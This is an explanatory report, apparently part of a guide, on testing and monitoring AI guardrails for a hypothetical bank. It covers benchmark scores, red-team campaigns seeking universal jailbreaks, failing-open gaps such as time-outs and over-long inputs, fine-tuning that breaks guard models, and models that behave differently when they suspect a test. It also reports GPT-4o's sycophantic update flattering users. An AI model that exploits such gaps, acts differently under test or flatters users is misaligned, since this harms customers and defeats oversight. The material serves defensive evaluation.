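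| Guardrail | Right verdicts, public | Right verdicts, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The 26-point fall disappears for LlamaGuard-3-8B, because it caught about a fifth of harmful prompts in both groups, but nearly all of the fall remains for the two strongest models. Young recommends judging guardrails by how little their performance falls on new prompts, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B ranked first by that measure. However, it caught only half of the harmful prompts and correctly classified only 66% of the harmless ones, so its small fall is not a reason to choose it.

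The cause of the remaining fall is uncertain. Qwen3Guard may have memorised public prompts, or the new prompts may be harder because Young wrote them to hide bad intentions behind professional language. Some may also have debatable labels. One of Young's published examples is a question about how organisations protect themselves against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information), which many banks would be glad to answer. The labellers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, but a particular bank could still reject some of the labels they agreed on.

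The size of the drop matters more to the bank than its cause. The bank cannot tell from a public score whether a guardrail will catch 90% or 30% of unpublished violations. Public benchmarks are still useful for screening out weak products and for noticing when an adjustment damages a guardrail's general ability. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* tracked six of them to detect such damage.

Even the prompt template around a test message can change a guardrail's score. Young ran ShieldGemma-2B on the same messages with seven templates, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. If a supplier tested with a different template from the one the enterprise uses, its score applies to a different guardrail configuration.

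### What happened when outsiders did the testing

The bank could hire an outside firm to build and run its tests. Singapore tried this on a larger scale in its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). The applications included an internal question-and-answer chatbot at the bank UOB, an email drafter for wealth managers at Standard Chartered and a virtual assistant at Changi Airport. Twelve of the applications served staff and five served outside users.

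Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17. Historical records were scarce or needed fresh labels, and off-the-shelf benchmarks were rarely suitable, except for testing general content safety in public-facing applications. Confidentiality or security restrictions caused difficulties in five cases, and in four the testers could not see enough of the application's internal steps. Deciding what to test took so long that little time was left to run the tests. Most firms used a few hundred test cases, and many projects took 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks.

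The Foundation concluded from the pilot that testers should choose risks to suit the application, expect to create their own test data, examine the steps inside the application as well as its final output, and use judge models with care. A judge model is a language model that labels results in place of a person. Most testers in the pilot used one, and they typically checked a sample of its labels against human labels.

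The wording of a judge's instructions can change what its score means. The Foundation points out that a "faithfulness" score can mean that the source supports an answer, or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If the bank's assistant answers that a transfer will arrive within two days and the fee schedule doesn't cover timing, the answer fails under the first meaning but passes under the second.

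The Changi Airport test also measured the share of refused requests that the assistant should have answered. A test that covered only attacks would have missed these false refusals.

The organisers chose not to look at the test results, so the pilot can't show how often outside testers found serious faults or whether the applications improved. It is good evidence about what makes testing difficult, though the participants were presumably more willing than most to let outsiders test their applications. The pilot became a continuing programme in July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

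### Letting people attack it

Attackers can adapt when a guardrail blocks something, which a fixed test set does not capture. In red teaming, the bank invites people to attack the system and lets them change their approach as they learn what works.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed test results for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) first describes a prototype that 183 people attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that would draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. However, the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power.

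Anthropic then built a version that needed less computation and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The success rate of the attacks fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7%.

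In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration of the system to the public for a week. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants had by the end, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration, not much more than the participants in the earlier test.

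*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. It compares versions by counting high-risk weaknesses, meaning attacks that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
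| Cheap first check, stronger second check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The figures for the final version come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which also reports that this version refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real traffic and needed about 1% more computation. Both are large improvements. At a refusal rate of 0.38%, the hypothetical bank would block about 3,800 legitimate messages a day, nearly four times its limit. At 0.05%, it would block about 500. But the bank shouldn't expect a rate that low, because attempted fraud looks much more like ordinary banking than requests about weapons look like ordinary conversation.

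The improvement in security is less certain. Even if the final version were no stronger than the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find only about four weaknesses, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but they are not, because one person may try many variations of a single idea. Different people also tested each version, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards along the way.

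Failing to find a jailbreak can be weak evidence that none exists. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the third version in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Testers can prove that a guardrail has a weakness by getting past it, but if they fail, other people, or the same testers with more time or different tools, might still succeed. The success rate in testing also doesn't predict the number of breaches in real use, which depends on how many people attack and how long they persist. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have an 89% chance of getting through at least once.

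Real attackers face some obstacles that invited testers do not. In Anthropic's demonstration, participants could see from an automatic grader when they were succeeding, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. A bank can also suspend an account after repeated blocked attempts. The red team should test that control too, because the time and number of attempts an attacker gets may matter more than the success rate of each attempt.

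### Testing the whole chain

Customers use the whole system, which can be bad even if its classifier is good. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that participants at an international meeting in San Diego agreed that evaluators should test systems as well as models, but had not settled on how.

The IMDA guide describes two ways to examine one part of a system. Testers can run the part alone or run the system with and without it. Anthropic's comparison of 86% with 4.4% uses the second method and shows what the classifiers add to the main model's own refusals. Both methods are useful for the bank's output check. If the main model refuses most bad requests, the output check will rarely receive a bad answer during a test of the full system, so testers should also give the check bad answers they have written.

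A correct final answer can also hide a fault. The assistant may state the right transfer fee after retrieving the wrong document if the two documents happen to agree that month. At Changi General Hospital, a participant in the Singapore pilot, testers compared the facts an application had extracted from medical reports with an expert's version. They then applied the official decision rules to those facts to check the application's final recommendation separately.

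Testers should check payments in the account ledger and ignore what the assistant writes. Using test accounts with no real money, they request $499 and then another $2 on the same day, which together exceed the $500 limit. They decline a payment on the confirmation screen and check that no money moves. They also cut the connection just after the payment system accepts a transfer, because an assistant that gets no reply may try again and pay the recipient twice.

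Interruptions can also keep a guardrail from returning a verdict in time. The surrounding software must then either let the message through (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Suppose the bank's input check times out on 0.5% of messages, or 5,000 a day. Failing open would let through about five violations a day if time-outs happened at random. Failing closed would block nearly 5,000 legitimate messages a day, five times the bank's limit on false blocks.

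Guardrail time-outs are unlikely to be random. Long or unusual messages may cause more of them, and someone who noticed this could exploit it. During a time-out, a sensible compromise is to let the assistant keep answering questions about fees but switch off its access to payments and account data. Reports of fraud should go to an employee. The testers then disable the guardrail and check whether the system behaves as described in the design document.

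A guardrail can also reply in time but fail to give a verdict. In Young's tests, two guardrail models answered the message instead of judging it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. If the bank's software blocks a message only when it finds the word "unsafe", it treats such a reply as permission, and the guardrail fails open with no error in the log.

Over-long inputs cause a similar problem. A guardrail might process only the first 4,000 words of a message while the main model processes 50,000. Testers can place the same violation at the beginning, middle and end of a long document to see where the guardrail misses it. The bank can fix the gap by checking the document in pieces, but each piece adds a chance of a false block. If that chance is 0.1% per piece and the errors are independent, a document in 20 pieces has about a 2% chance of a false block.

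### When two layers miss the same thing

The bank may try to meet its limits by putting one guardrail behind another. If each layer misses 5% of violations and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.25% (5% of 5%), or two or three of the bank's 1,000 daily violations. If both layers miss exactly the same messages, the second catches nothing more and 50 violations get through.

The general calculation is:

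combined miss rate = first layer's miss rate × share of those misses that the second layer also misses

If the second layer misses 40% of what gets past the first, the combined miss rate is 2%, which just meets the bank's limit of 20 misses a day but is still ten times too high for severe violations. If either layer can block a message and each wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate traffic, the combined false-block rate can reach 0.2%.

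Layered guardrails are unlikely to make completely independent errors, even when they come from different suppliers, because some messages are hard for every guardrail. In Young's test, 291 of the 1,445 prompts were misclassified by at least seven of the ten models. If the models' errors had been independent, the expected number would have been about 140, given each model's error rates on harmful and harmless prompts.

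Guardrails of different designs can complement each other. Li and colleagues scored three of them on the same samples. Their own guardrail, which compares a message with groups of known safe and unsafe examples, scored 0.99 on a set of harmful requests, where guessing would score 0.5. WildGuard, a language model, scored 0.79. On a set that contained harmless messages that look dangerous, their guardrail scored 0.62 and WildGuard scored 0.98.

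They then chained the two, sending messages to WildGuard whenever their own guardrail was unsure. The chain scored 0.94 on the messages that look dangerous, a large gain over their guardrail alone. But on the harmful requests the score fell from 0.99 to 0.84, because WildGuard overruled correct verdicts. These figures come from a revised version of the work, which replaced some numbers in the first version that had no traceable experimental records, so an independent repeat would be useful. The bank can run both of its own guardrails on the same test set and count the violations that get past the combination it plans to use, rather than assume either result applies to them.

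### Models that suspect a test

All of these tests assume that the main model behaves the same way in a test as with customers. Some recent models state in their output that they may be in a test, which weakens that assumption. If a model is more careful when a situation looks artificial, it may give bad answers more often in real use than it did before release. A model may also respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so the absence of such statements does not show that the assumption holds.

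The bank can make its tests harder to recognise by using the real system instructions, plausible account histories and messages in customers' own words. It can also rely more on controls that do not depend on the main model's behaviour. The $500 limit works the same way whether or not the model detects a test, and testers can check the output guardrail with bad answers they write themselves. But a guardrail built on a general-purpose language model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so the bank should check it with realistic messages too.

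## What do a guardrail's error rates mean on real traffic?

Suppose the bank finishes its tests and finds that the guardrail has a miss rate of 2% and a false-block rate of 1%. Both figures look low. On a day with one million messages, 1,000 of them violations, they lead to these results:

| | Violations | Legitimate messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 980 | 9,990 | 10,970 |
| Allowed | 20 | 989,010 | 989,030 |
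| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The guardrail catches 980 violations and misses 20, which just meets the bank's limit on misses. But it also blocks 9,990 legitimate messages, ten times the limit on false blocks. Precision, the share of blocked messages that were violations, is 980 ÷ 10,970, or about 9%.

When legitimate messages outnumber violations by 999 to 1, a guardrail that catches 98% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate messages will produce far more false alarms than correct flags, even if the tests measured both rates accurately. In 100,000 messages, it would be expected to flag 98 of the 100 violations and 999 of the 99,900 legitimate messages.

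The harm from a wrong block depends on what the bank does next. A fixed reply asking the customer to rephrase delays them by a few seconds. If the bank suspended the account behind every blocked message, about ten in eleven suspensions would be unjustified. Employees could check the blocks first, but at one minute each, a day's blocks would take them 183 hours.

### Why precision changes with the traffic

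The general formula uses the catch rate, which is 100% minus the miss rate and which researchers call recall:

precision = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ (base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false-block rate)

Odds give the same answer more quickly. The catch rate divided by the false-block rate is 98% ÷ 1% = 98, so a violation is 98 times as likely to be blocked as a legitimate message. Before a block, the odds that a message is a violation are 1 to 999. A block multiplies those odds by 98, making them 98 to 999, which is a probability of about 9%. For half of all blocks to be correct, the ratio would have to be 999. With the catch rate still at 98%, that requires a false-block rate of about 0.1%.

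*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) calculates the precision of a hypothetical defence against fraudsters who fake someone's voice or face. The defence stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of legitimate interactions. At these rates, its precision (the share of the interactions it flags that are attacks) is 47.6% if one interaction in 100 is an attack, 8.3% if one in 1,000 is, and 0.9% if one in 10,000 is.

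Precision is therefore a poor measure of whether a guardrail is getting better. If a wave of fraud raised the bank's violations from 1,000 to 10,000 a day, precision would rise from 9% to 50% and daily misses from 20 to 200, with no change to the guardrail.

A precision figure from a test set has the same problem, because whoever assembles the test set chooses its base rate. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports 99.73% precision for a guardrail on 607 test items, 369 of which were violations. The guardrail missed six violations and wrongly blocked one of the 238 harmless items, a false-block rate of 0.42%. At the same error rates on the bank's traffic, the guardrail would block about 4,200 legitimate messages a day, and its precision would be 19%.

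Even the 19% precision figure is very uncertain, because it depends on a single false block. One false block in 238 harmless messages is compatible with an actual false-block rate anywhere from 0.01% to 2.3%, so precision at the bank could be anywhere from 4% to 90%. To predict precision when violations are rare, the bank needs many more than 238 harmless test messages.

Some studies avoid the problem by reporting AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing classifiers, but it averages over every possible threshold, and the bank will use only one. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) finds that major studies of tools that flag defendants as likely to be violent also usually report AUC and rarely report precision at the threshold courts use.

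Ho and colleagues suggest running checks only at high-value decisions, where attacks are more common. Suppose 40,000 of the bank's daily messages ask for a payment or for account data, and 900 of the 1,000 violations are among them. With the same error rates, a guardrail that checked only those messages would block 391 legitimate ones and have a precision of 69%. But it would miss the 100 violations in the rest of the traffic, so the bank would still need some protection there.

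Another approach is to check every message with a classifier that uses little compute and send only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. In one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic, the first classifier passed about 10% of traffic to the second. The first can raise many false alarms because it never refuses anything itself. At the bank, the second classifier would see 100,000 messages a day, and about one in 100 would be a violation if the first had missed few violations. The harmless messages would be ones that look suspicious, so the second classifier would probably block a larger share of them than it would of harmless messages in general.

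### Moving the threshold

If the bank lowers the classifier's threshold, the guardrail catches more violations and also blocks more legitimate messages, because the two groups' scores overlap. These invented figures show how the example guardrail might behave at four thresholds:

| Blocks at a score of | Misses | False blocks | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 (10%) | 999 (0.1%) | 47% | 99.89% |
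| 0.7 | 50 (5%) | 2,997 (0.3%) | 24% | 99.70% |
| 0.5 | 20 (2%) | 9,990 (1%) | 9% | 99.00% |
| 0.3 | 10 (1%) | 29,970 (3%) | 3% | 97.00% |
| Never | 1,000 (100%) | 0 (0%) | – | 99.90% |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. Because nearly all messages are legitimate, it depends mostly on how many of those get through, and the 1,000 violations barely affect it. The guardrail that never blocks anything therefore has the highest accuracy. A supplier's advertised "99% accuracy" could describe the guardrail that misses 20 violations a day or one that misses all of them.

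A more useful measure is the number of extra false blocks for each extra violation caught. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 adds about 40 false blocks per extra violation caught. The next step adds 233, and the last about 2,000. At the $2 per false block that the bank assumed in its risk assessment, the last step costs roughly $4,000 per extra violation caught, which is far more than the cost of an ordinary miss but less than that of a severe one. The bank may therefore want a low threshold for rules about other people's accounts and a higher one for investment advice.

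None of these thresholds meets both of the bank's limits, 20 misses and 1,000 false blocks. If the bank cannot relax either limit, it needs a guardrail that separates the two groups better.

Engineers often set the threshold to produce a chosen false-block rate. They score a large sample of ordinary messages and pick the score that only 0.1% of them exceed. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers this way, using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The method needs no labels if real violations make up much less than 0.1% of the sample, which is plausible for requests about weapons. But at the bank, violations make up 0.1% of traffic, so if a perfect guardrail blocked 0.1% of messages, every block would be correct. The bank therefore has to label the flagged messages to find out how many are false blocks.

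### When the test set is harder than the traffic

Error rates can also mislead when the test set contains more difficult cases than real traffic does. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from EPAM, a software company, which built a prototype that sorts incoming emails and drafts replies. The prototype's guardrail used fixed patterns to check each draft for personal data and forbidden promises.

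On 29 labelled drafts, the guardrail caught 11 of 16 violations (a recall of 0.688) and wrongly blocked 4 of 13 clean drafts (a false-block rate of 0.308). Of the 15 drafts it blocked, 11 were violations (a precision of 0.733).

All the false blocks came from harmless numbers with the same format as sensitive ones. The guardrail mistook a 16-digit order reference and a 14-digit invoice number for card numbers, and a support ticket's number for a national identity number. The misses were sensitive numbers in unusual formatting, or promises in words that weren't on the guardrail's list.

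Better rules could prevent some of these errors. For example, card numbers contain a check digit, and about nine in ten random numbers fail the check, so a rule that runs it will ignore most order references.

Grynets and colleagues warn against reading the scores as rates on real traffic. Of the 29 drafts, 18 were straightforward (ten clear violations and eight clean), and the researchers wrote the other 11 to defeat the guardrail's known patterns. The same guardrail would probably have scored much better on a test set with fewer such drafts. The results are good evidence of how the guardrail fails, but not of how often it would fail on ordinary email.

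If the bank applied the rates to its own traffic anyway, it would predict 307,000 false blocks a day and a precision of 0.2%. That forecast would be no more reliable than the published 73%, since both are based on a different mix of messages from the bank's.

The sample is also very small. Eleven catches in 16 are compatible with an actual catch rate from 41% to 89%, and four false blocks in 13 are compatible with an actual false-block rate from 9% to 61%. Both ranges apply only to drafts written in the same way.

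A difficult test set can still help predict false blocks if the bank knows how common each kind of difficulty is in real traffic. Suppose the bank searches its call-centre records and finds that 0.5% of legitimate messages contain a long reference number, and tests show that the guardrail blocks 80% of these and 0.02% of all others. The overall false-block rate is then 0.5% × 80% + 99.5% × 0.02%, or about 0.42%. Almost all of the predicted false blocks come from messages with long reference numbers, so the engineers should start with those.

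### How many tests support a claim

The bank set a limit of 0.2% on the share of severe violations the guardrail may miss, so that it misses no more than one every ten days on average. Suppose the validators test the guardrail on 200 severe violations and it blocks them all. This doesn't show that the guardrail meets the limit, because one that misses 1% of severe violations would also block all 200 in 13% of such tests.

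To find out how high the true miss rate could plausibly be, the validators ask how likely a clean result would be at each possible rate. If the true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no misses in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A guardrail with a true miss rate above the limit would have no misses in n tests less than 5% of the time. For a limit of 0.2%, n is 3 ÷ 0.002, or about 1,500 tests.

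| Tests without a miss | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate | Severe misses a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 7 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 2.9 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.7 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.3 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.05 |

People will have to write most of the 1,500 test messages because severe violations are too rare in ordinary traffic to collect that many quickly. With 50 severe violations among a million messages a day, the bank would have to search 30 million messages to find 1,500.

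*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports limits of this kind for a monitor that checks whether the written procedures AI agents rely on have gone out of date. In 49 test cases nothing had changed, so any alarm would have been false, and the monitor raised none. The 95% interval for its false-alarm rate still ran from zero to 7.3%. The 3/n rule gives a lower limit of 6.1% (3/49) because it puts the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end, while a two-sided interval puts 2.5% at each end, which raises the numerator to about 3.7. Across all 599 cases that called for no alarm, the monitor again raised none, and the upper limit fell to 0.6%.

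*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to eight public test suites. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to support a claim that a failure rate is below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. The largest consists of 2,100 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, which would be of little use to the bank. Kaur still argues against dismissing such tests, because a clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of about 1%. However, a system that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would still produce a clean result 59% of the time.

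Requiring zero misses can also reject good guardrails. A guardrail with a true miss rate of 0.1%, half the bank's 0.2% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 1,500 tests without a miss. The bank can instead run more tests and allow a few misses. Allowing up to three misses in 3,900 tests supports the same limit and gives this guardrail a 45% chance of passing. Raising that chance to about 80% takes nearly 10,000 tests.

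### When the guardrail misses some

Suppose the validators run 2,000 tests with severe violations and the guardrail misses four. The observed miss rate is exactly 0.2%, but the true rate could well be higher. NIST's *Confidence intervals* gives Wilson's formula for the upper limit:

upper limit = [p + z²/2n + z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed miss rate, n is the number of tests, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% limit or 1.96 for a two-sided interval. With p = 0.002 and n = 2,000, the upper limit is 0.44%, more than twice the miss rate the bank can tolerate.

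When there are very few misses, NIST suggests an exact method that extends the calculation for tests with no misses. A computer finds the miss rate at which there would be a 5% chance of four or fewer misses in 2,000 tests. That rate is 0.46%, which is only slightly different from the result of Wilson's formula, and neither result comes close to supporting the 0.2% limit.

Many people learn a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n). NIST points out that its lower limit can be negative, which is impossible for a rate. The formula is even worse when a guardrail has no misses in testing. Then p is zero, so the margin of error is too, and 20 clean tests appear to prove the guardrail is perfect.

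### What breaks the formula

These limits all assume that the test messages are independent draws from the traffic the bank cares about, and that the bank counts the results correctly. Real tests break these assumptions in several ways, most of which make the guardrail look safer than it is.

**Near-duplicate prompts.** Suppose the 1,500 severe violations are really 60 ideas, each in 25 wordings. If the guardrail blocks one wording, it will probably block the others too, so each extra wording adds less information than a new idea would. Statisticians estimate the loss as follows:

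effective number of tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of wordings per idea, and ρ measures how similar the results are within an idea, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Even with ρ at 0.1, the 1,500 messages count as only about 440 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.2% to about 0.7%. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate and recommends a statistical model of the clustering where it matters. Fan and colleagues' 599 cases come from just 49 procedures, so their 0.6% limit may also be too low.

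The same tests can give different limits on an error rate, depending on what is counted. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false positives among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. Counting components separately for each test condition gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%. The protocol sensibly bases its safety decision on the 20 components and treats the 54 cases as descriptive.

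**Repeated tuning on the same test set.** A guardrail with a true miss rate of 0.2% has a 5% chance of passing 1,500 tests without a miss. If engineers try 20 versions with this miss rate and keep any that passes, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming their errors are unrelated. The chance is lower when versions make the same errors, as versions of one guardrail tend to do. Engineers can also get a clean result by adjusting the guardrail to block the messages it missed, without improving it on anything else, so the formula applies only to the part of the test set withheld from tuning.

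A guardrail built on a language model may block a message once and allow it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this kind of variation in a small language model's refusals by running each prompt 20 times with different random settings. A single run matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs matched it for 95%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of how often a prompt causes a failure settled after about 20 to 50 runs.

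Even the majority verdict overstates how well a guardrail works. If a message gets through 30% of the time, the majority verdict is "blocked", but a customer who sends it five times has an 83% chance of getting it through at least once. The bank should record how often each message gets through and average those rates.

But extra runs don't replace extra messages. Running 75 messages 20 times each produces 1,500 results that cover only 75 ways to break a rule. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and for one of the four, only about half of the responses were affected. A reader can calculate the share of prompts that led to harmful responses, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

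Some test messages may have the wrong label. Rereading every apparent miss (a message labeled "violation" that the guardrail allowed) will catch the ones that are actually harmless. But if validators reread nothing else, they will correct only the labels that make the guardrail look bad. A real violation labeled "legitimate" counts as a correct pass when the guardrail allows it, so no one has a reason to reread it. Validators should therefore also reread a random sample of the allowed messages, including some that the guardrail scored just below the threshold.

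The hardest problem to fix is that attackers choose their inputs, because more testing doesn't solve it. A guardrail with a 0.2% miss rate on test messages lets through about one in 500 of them. But an attacker who finds a message that works will send it again instead of picking another at random, and perhaps share it, so the miss rate on those messages could be close to 100%.

Kaur argues that a clean test result is evidence about live traffic only if there is some reason to think the test data resembles that traffic. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the test prompts differ from real attacks.

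Red teaming tests what attackers who choose their inputs can do. But if an expert makes 100 attempts, each based on what the last one revealed, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial because the attempts aren't independent. The bank therefore can't use 100 as n in the 3/n rule. A second trial would need different people who start from scratch.

One failed campaign can still be good evidence that a guardrail is strong if the team breaks weak guardrails much more often than strong ones. In Kaur's illustration, a team breaks 90% of weak guardrails and 10% of strong ones, so it fails against 10% of weak ones and 90% of strong ones. If it fails against the bank's guardrail, the odds that the guardrail is weak fall by a factor of nine (90% ÷ 10%). A team that breaks 90% of weak guardrails and 85% of strong ones has a higher overall success rate, but its failure lowers the odds only by a factor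 of 1.5 (15% ÷ 10%). The bank can learn something about a team's skill by first asking it to attack an older guardrail with known weaknesses. If the team can't break that one, its failure against the new one is little evidence that the new one is strong.

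## Why does a guardrail that passed its tests stop working?

A test result applies to the guardrail configuration the validators tested and to the main model, instructions, documents and customers the bank had at the time. Any of these can change after release. Drift is a change over time in the traffic, the model or the policy that can alter a guardrail's error rates, even if nobody changes the guardrail. A guardrail can also fail because of a software fault, which stops the check from running on some or all messages.

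### A new version of the main model

When a bank's supplier replaces the main model, the bank's guardrails stay the same but have different answers to check. Suppose the input check misses 50 violating requests a day. The old model refuses 80% of them and answers ten, and the output check misses one of those ten answers. If the new model refuses only 40%, it answers 30, and at the same miss rate three bad answers a day reach customers instead of one, even though the guardrails work as well as before.

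Newer models sometimes refuse less often than their predecessors. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases of models that handle images as well as text, and the newer GPT and Claude versions refused substantially less often.

A model update can also increase refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) ran 141 prompts about biological research, five times each, on three successive versions of Claude Opus. Going by the majority of the five runs, versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused exactly the same prompts. Version 4.7 refused 23 more but was no better at detecting harmful requests. A company that had moved from 4.5 to 4.6 without trouble might reasonably have expected the same from 4.7.

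*RAW* (2026) found similar swings in earlier models, with three versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024 refusing 11%, then 42%, then 26% of the riskiest prompts.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) is more reassuring. It found that refusals vary less between generations of one model family than between families. On a set of statements about demographic groups, for example, needless refusals rose only from 6.6% with Llama-2-7B to 8.6% with Llama-3.1-8B, and harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. That difference is small to someone choosing between suppliers, but the same two-point rise in the bank's legitimate traffic would mean about 20,000 more refused messages a day, 20 times the number of false blocks the bank tolerates.

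OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-documented case of a bad model update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company released the new version to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

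Most of the release tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Over the weekend, user feedback and internal monitoring made it clear that the model was sycophantic. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted roughly five days.

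OpenAI would probably have caught the problem if it had run a sycophancy test that could block the release, and it has since been adding one. Trial users' ratings could not replace such a test, because people often like being agreed with.

The bank's guardrails might not detect such a change. Suppose a customer writes, "The bank's security team just called and told me to move my savings to a safe account. That's right, isn't it?" An agreeable model may say yes. The answer contains no account data, investment advice or forbidden words, but the caller is a fraudster and the customer is about to lose the money.

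### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a bank's past conversations. It can weaken a model's safety training even when every example is harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier cases, including a Llama 2 chat model that became less safe after training on school mathematics problems.

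A guardrail that passed its tests can stop working after the model is fine-tuned on as few as 100 examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two safety-trained versions of a Llama 3 model resisted every attack in the test. After the researchers fine-tuned them on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, attacks succeeded 85.7% of the time against one version and 59.6% against the other. The models' performance on science questions and news fell much less, so a team that checked only whether its assistant was still useful could easily have missed the damage.

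Guard models may be vulnerable to fine-tuning too. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 Alpaca examples. The success rate of attacks on WildGuard rose from 9.2% to 17.1% across four public benchmarks. IBM's Granite Guardian went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none.

The Granite result is less solid than it looks because it rests on 20 prompts and a keyword search for refusals. That search suits guard models poorly because their job is to return a verdict. By the same measure, LlamaGuard refused 5% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 15% afterwards, which would imply that it was a very poor guard and that fine-tuning improved it. After fine-tuning, none of Granite's 20 replies was a refusal or a harmful answer, and several measures of how it separates harmful from harmless text were exactly zero.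 The training may simply have broken the model. A broken guard is still dangerous if the surrounding software lets content through when it gets no clear verdict.

A bank would also be more likely to fine-tune a guard on labelled banking messages than on general instructions, so the experiment is better evidence of what careless training can do than of what usually happens. The damage is avoidable. When Hossain and colleagues penalised changes to the features that separate harmful from harmless prompts, attacks on WildGuard succeeded 3.6% of the time, less often than before any fine-tuning.

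### The system prompt

The system prompt contains the instructions that the operator's software places before each conversation. Anyone with access can change it in seconds, and a single sentence can have a measurable effect.

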